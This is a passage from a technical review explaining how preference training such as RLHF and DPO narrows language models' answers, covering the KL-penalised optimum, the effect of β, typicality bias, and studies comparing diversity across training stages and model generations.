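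Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of tokens more random, did not consistently help. A model can vary its wording a great deal while expressing the same values. More runs would help, but slowly. If every prompt were alike, a 15 percent chance of at least one traditional answer in four runs would mean about a 4 percent chance in each run, and a developer would need about 23 runs for a 60 percent chance of getting one.

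The researchers instead propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes similar answers less likely in the same set. They implemented this by asking one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". Coverage of traditional values rose from 15 to 60 percent and coverage of survival values from 30 to 53 percent, although the researchers named neither in the instruction. This suggests that the models could already express these values but rarely did so by default.

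To see whether the wider choice improved training, the researchers built three versions of PRISM, an existing dataset of conversations about values. The first used independent answers from one Llama model, the second used PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third used negatively correlated answers from the same Llama model. GPT-4o acted as the rater, always choosing the answer closer to a given value, such as tradition. The researchers trained models on these choices with several methods, including DPO, and compared the trained models with the starting models.

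Successful training should make a model's answers express the chosen value more strongly than the original model's answers did. With independently written candidates, the trained models won only about half of their comparisons with the original, no better than chance, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. With negatively correlated candidates, they won about 70 to 90 percent. Training towards secular-rational and self-expression values also improved, because raters can show a preference for secular answers only if some of the alternatives are not secular.

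GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, so the experiment shows that models could learn GPT-4o's idea of traditional values. It doesn't show that people with those values would like the answers, and some of the answers might strike them as stereotypes. The instruction asked for differences in values, so it might do less to increase other kinds of variety, such as different plots for a story.

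Zhang, Milli and colleagues then used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. For the first message of each conversation, annotators chose among three negatively correlated answers and Llama's default. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and annotators explained 44 percent of their choices in writing. HH-RLHF has one rater per prompt, but at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment, so researchers can see how opinion divides on the same question.

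In the training experiment, GPT-4o applied a single value consistently, so there was no disagreement to average out, as there would be with real annotators. If 60 percent of annotators choose a secular reply to someone in mourning and 40 percent choose a religious one, the dataset will contain both preferences, but an ordinary reward model without information about who is asking will score the secular reply higher for everyone.

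## Why training turns a mild preference into near certainty

When 60 percent of annotators choose a secular reply to someone in mourning and 40 percent choose a religious one, the reward gap between the two replies is 0.41 points. If the starting model gives both replies equally often and β is 0.1, the model that best satisfies the training objective gives the secular reply 98 percent of the time. This jump comes from the objective and would happen even if the reward model matched people's preferences perfectly.

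### The best model under the objective

For any one prompt, the model that maximises the objective is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The formula divides each answer's reward by β, takes the exponential, and multiplies the result by the answer's starting probability, π₀(y). Dividing by Z, the sum of these products over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Rearranging the formula gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. If we put this in place of the reward in the objective, the starting probabilities cancel:

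E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z is the same for every model, so only the last term matters. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore highest only when π equals π*.

Z also cancels when we compare two answers, A and B:

π*(A) / π*(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) · exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

At β = 1, a reward gap of 1 point multiplies A's advantage by 2.7. At β = 0.1, the same gap counts as 10 points and multiplies it by about 22,000. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little unless we know the scale of the rewards. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from this same formula.

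### The income survey

Suppose the starting model recommends each of the four policies in the imagined survey a quarter of the time, and the exponentials of the rewards are proportional to the survey's shares of 55, 20, 15 and 10 percent. Slocum and colleagues prove that the best model then recommends each policy in proportion to its share raised to the power 1/β. The last column gives the effective number of policies.

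| β | Minimum wage | Job training | Basic income | Tax cuts | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.2% | 23.6% | 20.5% | 16.7% | 3.8 |
| 1 | 55% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 80.7% | 10.7% | 6.0% | 2.7% | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 99.996% | 0.004% | 0.0002% | 0.000004% | 1.0 |

At β = 1, the model matches the survey, so it has distributional pluralism. At β = 0.1, the top of the range Slocum and colleagues call usual, the model recommends job training about once in 25,000 answers and tax cuts about once in 25 million. It has lost distributional pluralism and almost all of its sample diversity.

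At β = 0.1, the penalty is too small to keep the model from moving from an even split to recommending the minimum wage every time. That move raises the average reward by 1.00 points, and the penalty for it is only 0.14 points. At β = 1, the penalty is 1.39 points, which is more than the gain.

Developers have a good reason to use a low β. Suppose raters choose a correct answer over a common misconception 90 percent of the time, and the starting model gives the two equally often. At β = 1, the best model would still repeat the misconception in 10 percent of its answers, while at β = 0.1 it would practically never do so. Slocum and colleagues compare this to majority voting, which removes random errors by individual raters. However, nothing in the objective distinguishes a rater's mistake from a minority view.

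Sharpening can also hurt problem solving. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem where 60 percent of the preferred solutions use classical geometry and 40 percent use coordinates. If only coordinates solve the problem, a model at β = 0.1 would try the wrong method about 98 times in 100.

### What the example assumes

Deriving the rewards from the survey's shares requires the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to choices among more than two answers. Under this model, people who had to choose between the minimum wage and job training would split 55 to 20, but real preferences may not fit the model. In the earlier version of the survey with full rankings, job training had the highest Borda count. If raters compared every pair of policies equally often, a reward model fitted to their choices would put job training about 0.6 points ahead. At β = 0.1, the assistant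 would then recommend job training more than 99 percent of the time, although only 20 percent of people put it first.

The example also leaves out answers that mention several policies. If an answer that described all four had the highest reward, a low β would make the model give that answer nearly every time. Its answers would show Overton pluralism but hardly any sample diversity.

The starting model is unlikely to favour all policies equally. Suppose it recommends job training 70 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. A high β preserves much of this bias. At β = 1, the best model recommends job training 64 percent of the time and the minimum wage 25 percent, so it no longer matches the survey. Lowering β reduces the bias but exaggerates the raters' preference. At β = 0.1, the best model recommends the minimum wage 99.97 percent of the time.

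Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that even with a perfect reward model and β = 1, training reproduces people's preferences only if the starting model is uniform. They call the extreme case, in which the trained model disregards minority preferences altogether, "preference collapse". If the starting model gives an answer almost no probability compared with its rival, the trained model will do the same, even if many raters prefer it.

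Such extreme starting points were common in their experiments. In pairs of answers from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, one answer often had nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Ten extra tokens with a probability of one half each make an answer about a thousand times less likely. The survey example avoids this problem by treating each policy as a single answer.

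Xiao and colleagues also note that, without any penalty, if 51 percent of people prefer one of two answers, the model that maximises reward always gives that answer. With the penalty and a uniform starting model, the formula gives it 60 percent of the time at β = 0.1 and 98 percent at β = 0.01, the two ends of the usual range.

### Equally good answers

When two answers have the same reward, the exponential term is the same for both, so training leaves their relative probabilities unchanged at any β. Three equally good jokes with starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would keep those probabilities. In theory, training preserves the starting model's diversity among equally good answers, but it cannot make a rare joke more common.

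But exact ties are probably rare. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a paper on training with automatically checked answers, argues that different solution strategies are unlikely to have equal effective rewards in practice. Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms. If 55 percent of people happened to choose one, the best model would use it 88 percent of the time at β = 0.1 and practically always at β = 0.01. An equally small error in the reward model would have the same effect.

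A consistent preference for familiar text would push training in the same direction each time, whereas random errors would favour different kinds of answers on different prompts.

### A preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters have such a preference, which they call typicality bias. They base the idea on psychological research showing that people tend to like things they have seen before, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They measure how typical an answer is by its log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a base model gives it, and write the reward as

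r(y) = r_true(y) + α · ln π₀(y)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the weight that raters put on familiarity. The formula also includes a noise term, which cancels because it depends only on the prompt. If α is zero, familiarity has no effect of its own.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that had the same correctness rating. The answer that was more predictable according to a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. When the difference in predictability between two answers went from one standard deviation below zero to one above, the first answer's chance of being rated more helpful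 rose by 17 to 19 percentage points. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates of α were slightly lower, at 0.46 to 0.49.

They also checked four preference datasets with five other base models. The models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one 54 to 62 percent of the time. This check is weaker evidence about human taste because it did not control for correctness, and GPT-4 rather than people made the choices in one dataset.

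Putting the biased reward into the formula for the best model gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". For equally good answers the last factor is the same, so training raises each starting probability to the power 1 + α/β and rescales the results to add up to 1. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. The three jokes, which started at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, end up at about 0.966, 0.032 and 0.002. At β = 1 the exponent is only 1.57, and they end up at 0.59, 0.27 and 0.14. The bias has a large effect in this example only because β is low.

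### Problems with the typicality argument

Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated α from an answer's average log-likelihood per token, but the derivation of the exponent uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer. If raters respond to the average, the exponent for answers of L tokens is 1 + α/(βL), which equals 6.7 only when L is 1. For three jokes of 25 tokens each, the exponent would be about 1.23, and the final probabilities would be 0.54, 0.29 and 0.17. For texts of 200 tokens, training would hardly change the starting proportions.

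The bias could still matter for answers that differ a lot in predictability per token. When predictability was measured with Llama, an answer one standard deviation more predictable than its rival had 1.42 times the odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating. At β = 0.1, training raises 1.42 to the tenth power, which multiplies the answer's odds by about 33. The correction rules out the dramatic narrowing among jokes that are almost equally predictable, but a plain story could still displace a more unusual one of the same quality.

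It is also unclear whether raters were responding to familiarity. The answers in each pair had equal correctness ratings, but one may have been clearer, better organised or more complete. If clear writing is more predictable under a base model, α partly reflects a preference for clarity, which a developer would want to keep. Predictability may also reflect similarity to a particular model's style. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of biases in reward models, compared reward scores with how likely answers were under one language model relative to others. The results suggested a bias towards the styles of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Their answers are common in public preference data, so reward models may have learned to reward a style that appeared often in training.

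If typicality bias were the main cause of narrowing, preference training should make a model's writing noticeably more predictable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested two small open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, as base models, after imitation training, and after DPO. At each stage the models wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, and a base model from the other family was used to measure each token's surprisal, which is higher for less predictable tokens. After imitation training, surprisal was 9.2 percent lower than at the base stage for OLMo-2 and 24.9 percent lower for Zephyr. After DPO, it was 7.0 and 24.0 percent lower than at the base stage, so by this measure DPO made the stories no more predictable.

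Another measure gave a different result. Relative to its base model, the final OLMo-2 model assigned considerably higher probability to the DPO stories than to the imitation-stage ones. DPO may therefore have moved the writing towards a style specific to the model family without making it more predictable in general. Neither measure shows how diverse the samples are, since a model could repeat the same plot in surprising words.

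Nik Khah and Bahreini also tested whether training makes models prefer predictable stories when they act as judges. If it did, developers who used those judges to train new models could strengthen the bias with each generation. Each judge was asked which of two stories was better. No trained judge's estimated preference for the predictable story was as much as one percentage point higher than its base model's. But with only ten prompts, the study could not rule out an increase of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

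### How far real training goes

The formula describes where training would end if it reached the best possible model, but developers often stop earlier. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first researchers to use RLHF on language models set a target for the KL divergence and used a controller that raised β when the model had moved too far and lowered β when it had not moved far enough. Limiting the overall divergence does not necessarily preserve variety on each prompt, because a model could settle on a single answer to divisive questions while changing little on others.

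Xiao and colleagues note that stopping training early reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because training is still moving towards the same biased target. In their experiments with standard RLHF on Llama-2-7B, the entropy of the answers was 1.05 at β = 1 and 0.92 at β = 0.1. The answers were less varied at the lower β, but the model was still far from giving a single answer.

Training can also leave a model less varied than the formula predicts. Dymetman shows this with a toy model that writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A checker gives a reward of 1 to the nine sequences whose first and last tokens match and 0 to the other 18. Because these nine earn the same reward, the best model would keep their starting proportions. But the toy model chose its third token based only on the second, so it could not represent that solution. At β = 0.2, three of the valid sequences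 made up 97 percent of its output, and at β = 0.1, just one did.

The toy model could have stayed much closer to the ideal distribution, but only by producing more invalid sequences. At a low β, a small gain in validity outweighs a large loss of variety, and the model can easily produce valid output by repeating one valid sequence. Dymetman also tried a model that could represent the ideal solution. It too collapsed at low values of β, because the strong early push towards valid sequences led it to concentrate on a few of them. Large language models are far more flexible than this toy model, so the experiment shows a possible cause of collapse but not how large its effect is in practice.

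Other stages of training can also change how varied a model's answers are. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that the effect of imitation training on variety depends on the model and the data, and that some models' output is more varied than the text they are supposed to match.

### Whether the KL penalty is to blame

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the training objective itself causes collapse. Even a training algorithm that works perfectly will produce a narrow model, because a low β turns small differences in reward into enormous differences in probability. They add that when answers earn equal rewards, training preserves any imbalance between them in the starting model. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence does not reliably preserve variety either,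 although many researchers had expected it to.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue the opposite, that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse because any answer the starting model might give keeps a probability above zero. The probability does stay above zero, but in the survey example at β = 0.1 the probability of recommending tax cuts is one in 25 million, which a user would never notice was different from complete collapse.

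A third position is that the reward term causes the collapse and the penalty only resists it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this argument, and the 51/49 example supports it, since removing the penalty entirely makes the result more extreme. Slocum and colleagues nevertheless blame the penalty, because it does two jobs at once:

−β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · H(π) + β · E[ln π₀(y)]

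H(π) is the entropy of the trained model's answers, so the first term rewards variety. The second rewards answers to which the starting model gives high probability. When a developer lowers β to let the model move away from its starting point, the reward for variety shrinks as well. The two positions are compatible. The reward term pushes the model towards one answer, and the penalty protects variety poorly because developers cannot increase its reward for variety without also tying the model more closely to its starting point.

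### If raters had no bias towards familiar text

The explanations make different predictions for raters who judged only quality (α = 0). The table shows what each explanation alone predicts for the three equally good jokes and the income survey when β is low.

| Explanation | Three equally good jokes | Income survey |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality bias (Zhang, Yu and colleagues) | Starting proportions remain | No narrowing from this cause |
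| Majority-favouring optimisation (Xiao and colleagues) | Starting proportions remain | Minimum wage nearly certain, unless the starting model almost never recommends it |
| Collapse by design (GX-Chen and colleagues) | Starting proportions remain if rewards tie exactly; otherwise one joke may dominate | Minimum wage nearly certain, unless the starting model almost never recommends it |
| Limits of the model and its training (Dymetman) | One joke may dominate even if rewards tie exactly | Even less variety than the formula predicts |

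Typicality bias is not necessary for narrowing, because narrowing also appears in models trained without human raters. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a common pattern in models trained on answers checked automatically, with no preference for familiar text. The models become more likely to solve a problem on a single attempt but often less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts, which suggests that they are trying fewer approaches. Typicality bias could still be an additional cause when people do the judging, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues say that it adds to the effects of the algorithm.

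They go too far, though, in calling mode collapse an inherent property of preference data. In their formula, the sharpening depends on α divided by β, so the same data would reduce variety much less at a higher β. Removing the bias from the data would also restore only some kinds of variety. It could bring back unusual jokes and stories that raters had undervalued, but the 10 percent of people who sincerely prefer tax cuts would still almost never see their view recommended.

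## Whether preference training has made answers more alike

In theory, preference training can make a model almost always give an answer that people prefer only 60% of the time. To find out how much real assistants' answers have narrowed, researchers have mostly measured the diversity of a model's sampled answers and the similarity between different models' answers.

### An early comparison

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared versions of LLaMA 7B, a small base model from Meta. One version was trained only to imitate sample answers, and another was then also trained with RLHF. They also tested best-of-16 sampling, in which the imitation model writes 16 answers and a reward model picks the best.

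The researchers tested how well each approach handled inputs unlike its training data, which they called generalisation. Models trained to summarise Reddit posts had to summarise news articles, and models trained on ordinary instructions had to follow instructions with several steps. GPT-4 judged the results. The RLHF models beat the imitation models throughout, and their performance also dropped much less on the multi-step instructions, which were the hardest change.

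But RLHF made the summaries less varied. When the researchers sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts, the RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much more alike than the imitation model's, in both wording and embedding similarity. A third measure, based on how often summaries contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference. Even summaries of different posts were slightly more alike after RLHF, as if the model had settled into one style. Best-of-16 also used a reward model, but its summaries of different posts were at least as varied as the imitation model's in wording and embedding similarity, so the reward model alone doesn't explain why RLHF's were more alike.

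Kirk and colleagues, however, saw no meaningful difference in diversity between their instruction-following models, which are closer to a general assistant. They suspected that their measures, designed for texts of about a sentence, worked badly on long answers. When they tried a heavier KL penalty, performance fell, as expected, but the summaries also became less varied. According to the formula for the best possible model, a large enough penalty weight β would restore variety, so the trained models may have been some way from that optimum.

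### The Artificial Hivemind

Two years later, Jiang and colleagues looked for repetition in finished assistants. They collected 26,070 open-ended prompts from real chatbot users and tested models on 100 of them. In 79 percent of model-prompt pairs, the model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The researchers called this pattern the "Artificial Hivemind".

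Some of the overlap was word for word. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, shared several phrases in their descriptions of an iPhone case. For each prompt, the researchers also picked the 50 most similar answers from among those of 25 models. On average, these 50 came from about eight models, though all of them could have come from one if every model had its own distinctive answer.

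Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 judgements of each of 500 pairs. Reward models matched these ratings less well when people thought the answers were about equally good or when raters disagreed. Such errors matter because a low β magnifies small differences in reward. But part of the drop is probably statistical, because correlations tend to fall when the answers hardly differ in quality.

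In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues questioned how much of this similarity reflects shared ideas. They found that when two answers to the same prompt had different ideas, 20 to 32 percent of the pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Same-prompt pairs in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so sharing a prompt explains only part of the measured similarity.

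They also disputed the study's best-known example, a plot in which metaphors about time appeared to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". A two-dimensional plot captured only 25 to 41 percent of the variation in their own data, and one clustering method found between 22 and 41 groups for each topic they tested. Time was also one of the least varied of their 12 topics. In the original researchers' data, weaving appeared in only 3.3 percent of the metaphors, too few to make much of a second cluster.

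The re-analysis still finds heavy repetition. The river appeared in 90.2 percent of the original metaphors for time and in 80.5 percent of those Schaeffer and colleagues collected from newer Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models. So a person who switched between these companies' assistants would usually have got the same comparison. It isn't clear how unusual that is, because neither study asked people for metaphors. If most people also compare time to a river, the models may repeat the cliché about as often as people do.

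*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compared stories from ten models with human-written ones, using human judges and three automated methods. The human stories were consistently less alike than the models' stories, and stories from the same model were especially similar. Comparing models with many writers is more useful for judging what readers will see, because a great many people use the same few models, though a single writer asked for fifty stories might also repeat themselves.

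Models also repeat themselves in smaller creative choices. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied stories from 20 models and found that names such as Elara and Elias kept recurring. With ordinary prompting, two characters picked at random from one model's stories had the same first name 7.3 percent of the time on average. *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that ten models repeatedly drew their analogies from a narrow set of subjects.

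None of this shows that preference training is responsible. Jiang and colleagues did not determine the cause, but listed the original training text and contamination between models among the possibilities. Testing whether preference training contributes requires comparing the same model before and after it.

### Which stage of training narrows answers

Tuned models usually give less varied answers than the base models they came from. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) had models write stories beginning "Once upon a time", then used another model to label features such as genre, location and the main character's name. The tuned models' stories were substantially less varied than the base models' under every prompting method tried. But tuning usually includes training models to imitate sample answers as well as preference training, so either could be the cause.

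Mozo Quesada and colleagues summarise the research as showing that imitation training preserves diversity and DPO reduces it. Their source is Liu's *The Alignment Tax* (2026). Liu sampled ten answers to each question in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and counted how often all ten had essentially the same meaning. For Zephyr, this happened on 0.0 percent of questions at the base stage, 1.5 percent after imitation training and 4.0 percent after DPO.

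DPO had the larger effect, but imitation accounted for more than a third of the rise. The effect also varies widely between models. Liu found a rate of only 0.5 percent for a version of Tülu 3 trained with DPO. For Qwen3-14B, the rate was 1.0 percent for the base model and 28.5 percent for the tuned one, but this comparison doesn't separate the stages of training. The measure is also strict, since it wouldn't count a drop from ten different answers to two.

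Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, give a fuller account using Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy from every stage of training. Two versions, Think and Instruct, went through imitation, DPO and reinforcement learning in the same order but on different data. They measured diversity as the average embedding distance between 16 answers to the same prompt, across 15 tasks ranging from mathematics to fiction.

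Think lost 62 percent of the base model's diversity during imitation and another 4 points during DPO. Instruct was 38 percent below the base model after imitation and lost another 23 points during DPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Think's imitation data consisted of about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, while Instruct's examples came from more sources. Instruct's imitation stage also started from the narrowed Think model, so its smaller loss reflects a partial recovery of diversity. DPO may have removed less diversity from Think because less was left.

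In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) measured how far a model's repeated answers depart from proportions stated in the prompt. An error of 0 means a perfect match, and larger errors usually come from giving one answer too often. In OLMo-2, an earlier model in the same series as Olmo 3, the error grew at every training stage.

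| Measure | Base | After imitation | After DPO | After final reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with ten equivalent answers, Zephyr (Liu) | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% | No such stage |
| Diversity relative to base, Olmo 3 Think (Karouzos and colleagues) | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Diversity relative to base, Olmo 3 Instruct (Karouzos and colleagues) | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Error in matching stated proportions, OLMo-2 (Jang and colleagues) | 0.236 | 0.321 | 0.411 | 0.442 |

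Variety fell during DPO in every row, but it had already fallen during imitation. The effects of the two stages are also hard to separate completely, because developers often train a model to imitate answers written by other assistants. If those assistants had lost variety through their own preference training, the new model would learn from less varied examples before any rater compared its answers. Nearly all the evidence comparing the stages comes from small open models, since companies rarely publish intermediate versions of their leading assistants.

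Preference training does not always reduce the variety that matters to a user. When Jain and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct further preference training, the number of answers that differed in ways relevant to the task did not fall sharply and sometimes rose. However, the model had already been through preference training, so it may have had little variety left to lose.

Reinforcement learning need not reduce diversity much either. Karouzos and colleagues also tested versions of Olmo 3 that applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without imitation or DPO. These versions kept 93 percent of the base model's diversity on average. They learned mostly from rewards for things like correct mathematics and working code, so the result is only weak evidence about how reinforcement learning from human preferences affects diversity.

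### What the lost variety was worth

Some of the variety in a base model's answers comes from mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurements on correct answers alone. On a test of following instructions about format, 83 percent of the drop in diversity remained. On a test of writing short programs, only 38 percent did, so most of the drop there came from the trained model giving fewer wrong answers.

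Fiction has no wrong answers to remove, but quality still matters. The base model's 16 stories for a prompt were about as varied as 6.9 completely different stories, while the tuned models' 16 were about as varied as 2.6. Yet a GPT model used as a judge picked the tuned models' stories over the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. The versions trained with reinforcement learning alone wrote stories almost as varied as the base model's, but won only about half of their comparisons with it. A reader who wants one good story would be better off with a tuned model, but a teacher collecting sixteen examples for a class might want more variety.

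The tuned models expressed a narrower range of ideas without using a narrower vocabulary. On the fiction prompts, one measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in Think, while embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who checked only for repeated words could conclude that training had made the model's answers more varied.

### Chat templates and training data

Assistants normally receive each message inside a chat template, a fixed format with special markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models the same instructions with and without this template. Answers varied more without the template in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. When Llama 3 8B Instruct completed stories from one collection, the average embedding distance between its completions was 0.19 with the template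 and 0.38 without.

Preference training isn't needed for this effect. One of the five models, a version of Tülu 3, had been trained only by imitation, and the template still lowered its diversity on eight of nine tasks. Yun and colleagues suggest that models associate the template with the behavior they learned during tuning. If so, the tuned model can still produce some of the lost variety. However, a model may also give off-task answers when the format is unfamiliar, and a measure based on embedding distance would count those answers as diversity.

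Karouzos and colleagues made Think, a reasoning model, answer directly without writing out its reasoning. Its final answers became less accurate but hardly more varied.

Researchers can sometimes trace a repeated idea to particular training examples. According to Mozo Quesada and colleagues, Hamilton and Mimno traced a story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's later training data. The examples developers chose seem to explain that pattern better than raters' general taste for the familiar.

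*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* showed in September 2026 that further imitation can also correct a model's diversity. The paper divided how often two answers from a model matched by how often two answers from different people matched. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied than people. On survey questions, three of four small tuned models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where the paper compared solutions by similarity rather than exact matches, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than people.

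After the researchers trained the models on enough human answers, the ratios moved close to 1 on the surveys and towards 1 on the programming problems, from above and below. Imitation therefore moves a model towards the variety of its examples, whether that means more variety or less. This is consistent with the large losses of variety in Olmo 3 Think, whose examples came from two models. A developer who wants human variety needs examples from a varied group of humans, and the experiment provided these only for specific tasks, not for everything an assistant does.

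### Models that can describe variety but not produce it

A model whose answers have become less varied may still have the underlying information. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent of the time, and it answered A in all 200 runs. When they reversed the proportions, it switched to B, so the instruction did affect the answer. When they asked for the distribution instead of a single answer, GPT-4o correctly gave the 70/30 split.

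They scored the results by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Always answering A in the 70/30 task gives an error of 0.30. Over five such tasks, the average error was 0.52 when GPT-4o produced one answer at a time and 0.03 when it described the distribution. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the 0.52 error only to 0.43. The model was also poor at picking at random when it had no proportions to match. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78 percent of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52 percent.

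Raising the temperature would not have fixed this. On some tasks, the model's first choice was more than a million times as likely as its second, a gap of 14 in natural-log probability. Temperature divides that gap, so getting back to 70/30 would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows a maximum of 2.

The figure of 0.03 overstates the contrast, because the prompts stated the proportions and the model could repeat them. A test with American opinion surveys was fairer, since the model had to supply the proportions itself. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 questions while playing 100 people with different backgrounds, then pooled the answers. The average error against the real survey results was 0.46. When they instead asked the model what share of people would choose each option, the error fell to 0.22, which is still far from accurate.

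As with other losses of variety, preference training seems to make the problem worse but is not its only cause. The tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models all had larger average errors than their base versions, by 0.15 to 0.34. The tuned Mistral model, according to its public description, was trained by imitation but not RLHF. The base models were also unreliable, each failing two of the five tasks. Extra training on computer code, without instructions to follow, left a Qwen model about as accurate as before.

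An assistant might therefore be able to report that 10 percent of people favour tax cuts to reduce inequality, yet recommend a higher minimum wage every time. Some prompting methods use this remaining knowledge to restore variety in the answers.

### Three years of models

If assistants from different companies became more alike with each generation, switching between them would offer a person less and less variety. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model completed the Alternate Uses Task, a standard creativity test, by suggesting unusual uses for ten everyday objects. Each also answered the 100 prompts from the Artificial Hivemind study. The researchers grouped the models by release date into nine periods and compared only models from different providers.

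On the Alternate Uses Task, the average embedding distance between models fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest. On the 100 everyday prompts, it fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, with most of the decline since 2025. To check that the trend did not depend on any single model, the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different models representing each provider. The distance fell every time on both sets of prompts.

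Answers clearly became more alike, but the change on everyday prompts was small. On the Alternate Uses Task, the researchers compared each model's whole list of uses as one text, so some of the increased similarity may be in length or layout. They also took only one answer per model for each prompt, so the study measures similarity between models, not how much one model's answers to the same prompt vary.

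Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, used 25 measures of content and style to check whether answers have become more alike. They tested 15 open models, one from each of five families for each year from 2024 to 2026, and collected at least 30 answers from each model to each of 279 prompts. Newer models repeated themselves more across answers to the same prompt. Of the 22 measures of sample diversity that changed significantly, 17 fell.

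The results for similarity between models were quite different. Embedding distance fell by 10 percent, in line with the trend that Patel and colleagues found. But on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly, models became less alike. They diverged most in how they ended their answers, followed by how they opened them and the richness of their vocabulary. When the researchers matched answers sentence by sentence, the average distance in content also rose by 9.6 percent.

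Sentence-level measures probably deserve more weight when they disagree with whole-answer measures about content. Eight people judged how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning, and their judgements correlated more strongly with the sentence-level measure (0.61) than with ordinary embedding similarity (0.42). Newer models may therefore cover the same general themes but make somewhat different points about them. The two studies also tested different models, and the trend reported by Qiu and colleagues included no large commercial assistants.

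Neither trend isolates the effect of preference training, because models released in different years also differ in size, design and training text. Qiu and colleagues therefore compared two open models, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, at matching stages. The embedding distance between their answers fell from 0.252 after imitation to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after the final reinforcement learning. Sentence-level content and wording also became more alike, while the models' use of headings and their opening and closing phrases diverged. This is fairly direct evidence that preference training can make the content of different models' answers more alike. But the Allen Institute for AI built both models, and models from companies with separate raters and data might not converge as much.

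## Which viewpoints and claims users are shown

Similarity measures do not show which views an answer includes, so researchers have also studied what the answers contain. They first gave models opinion surveys and later analysed ordinary written answers.

### Models and public opinion

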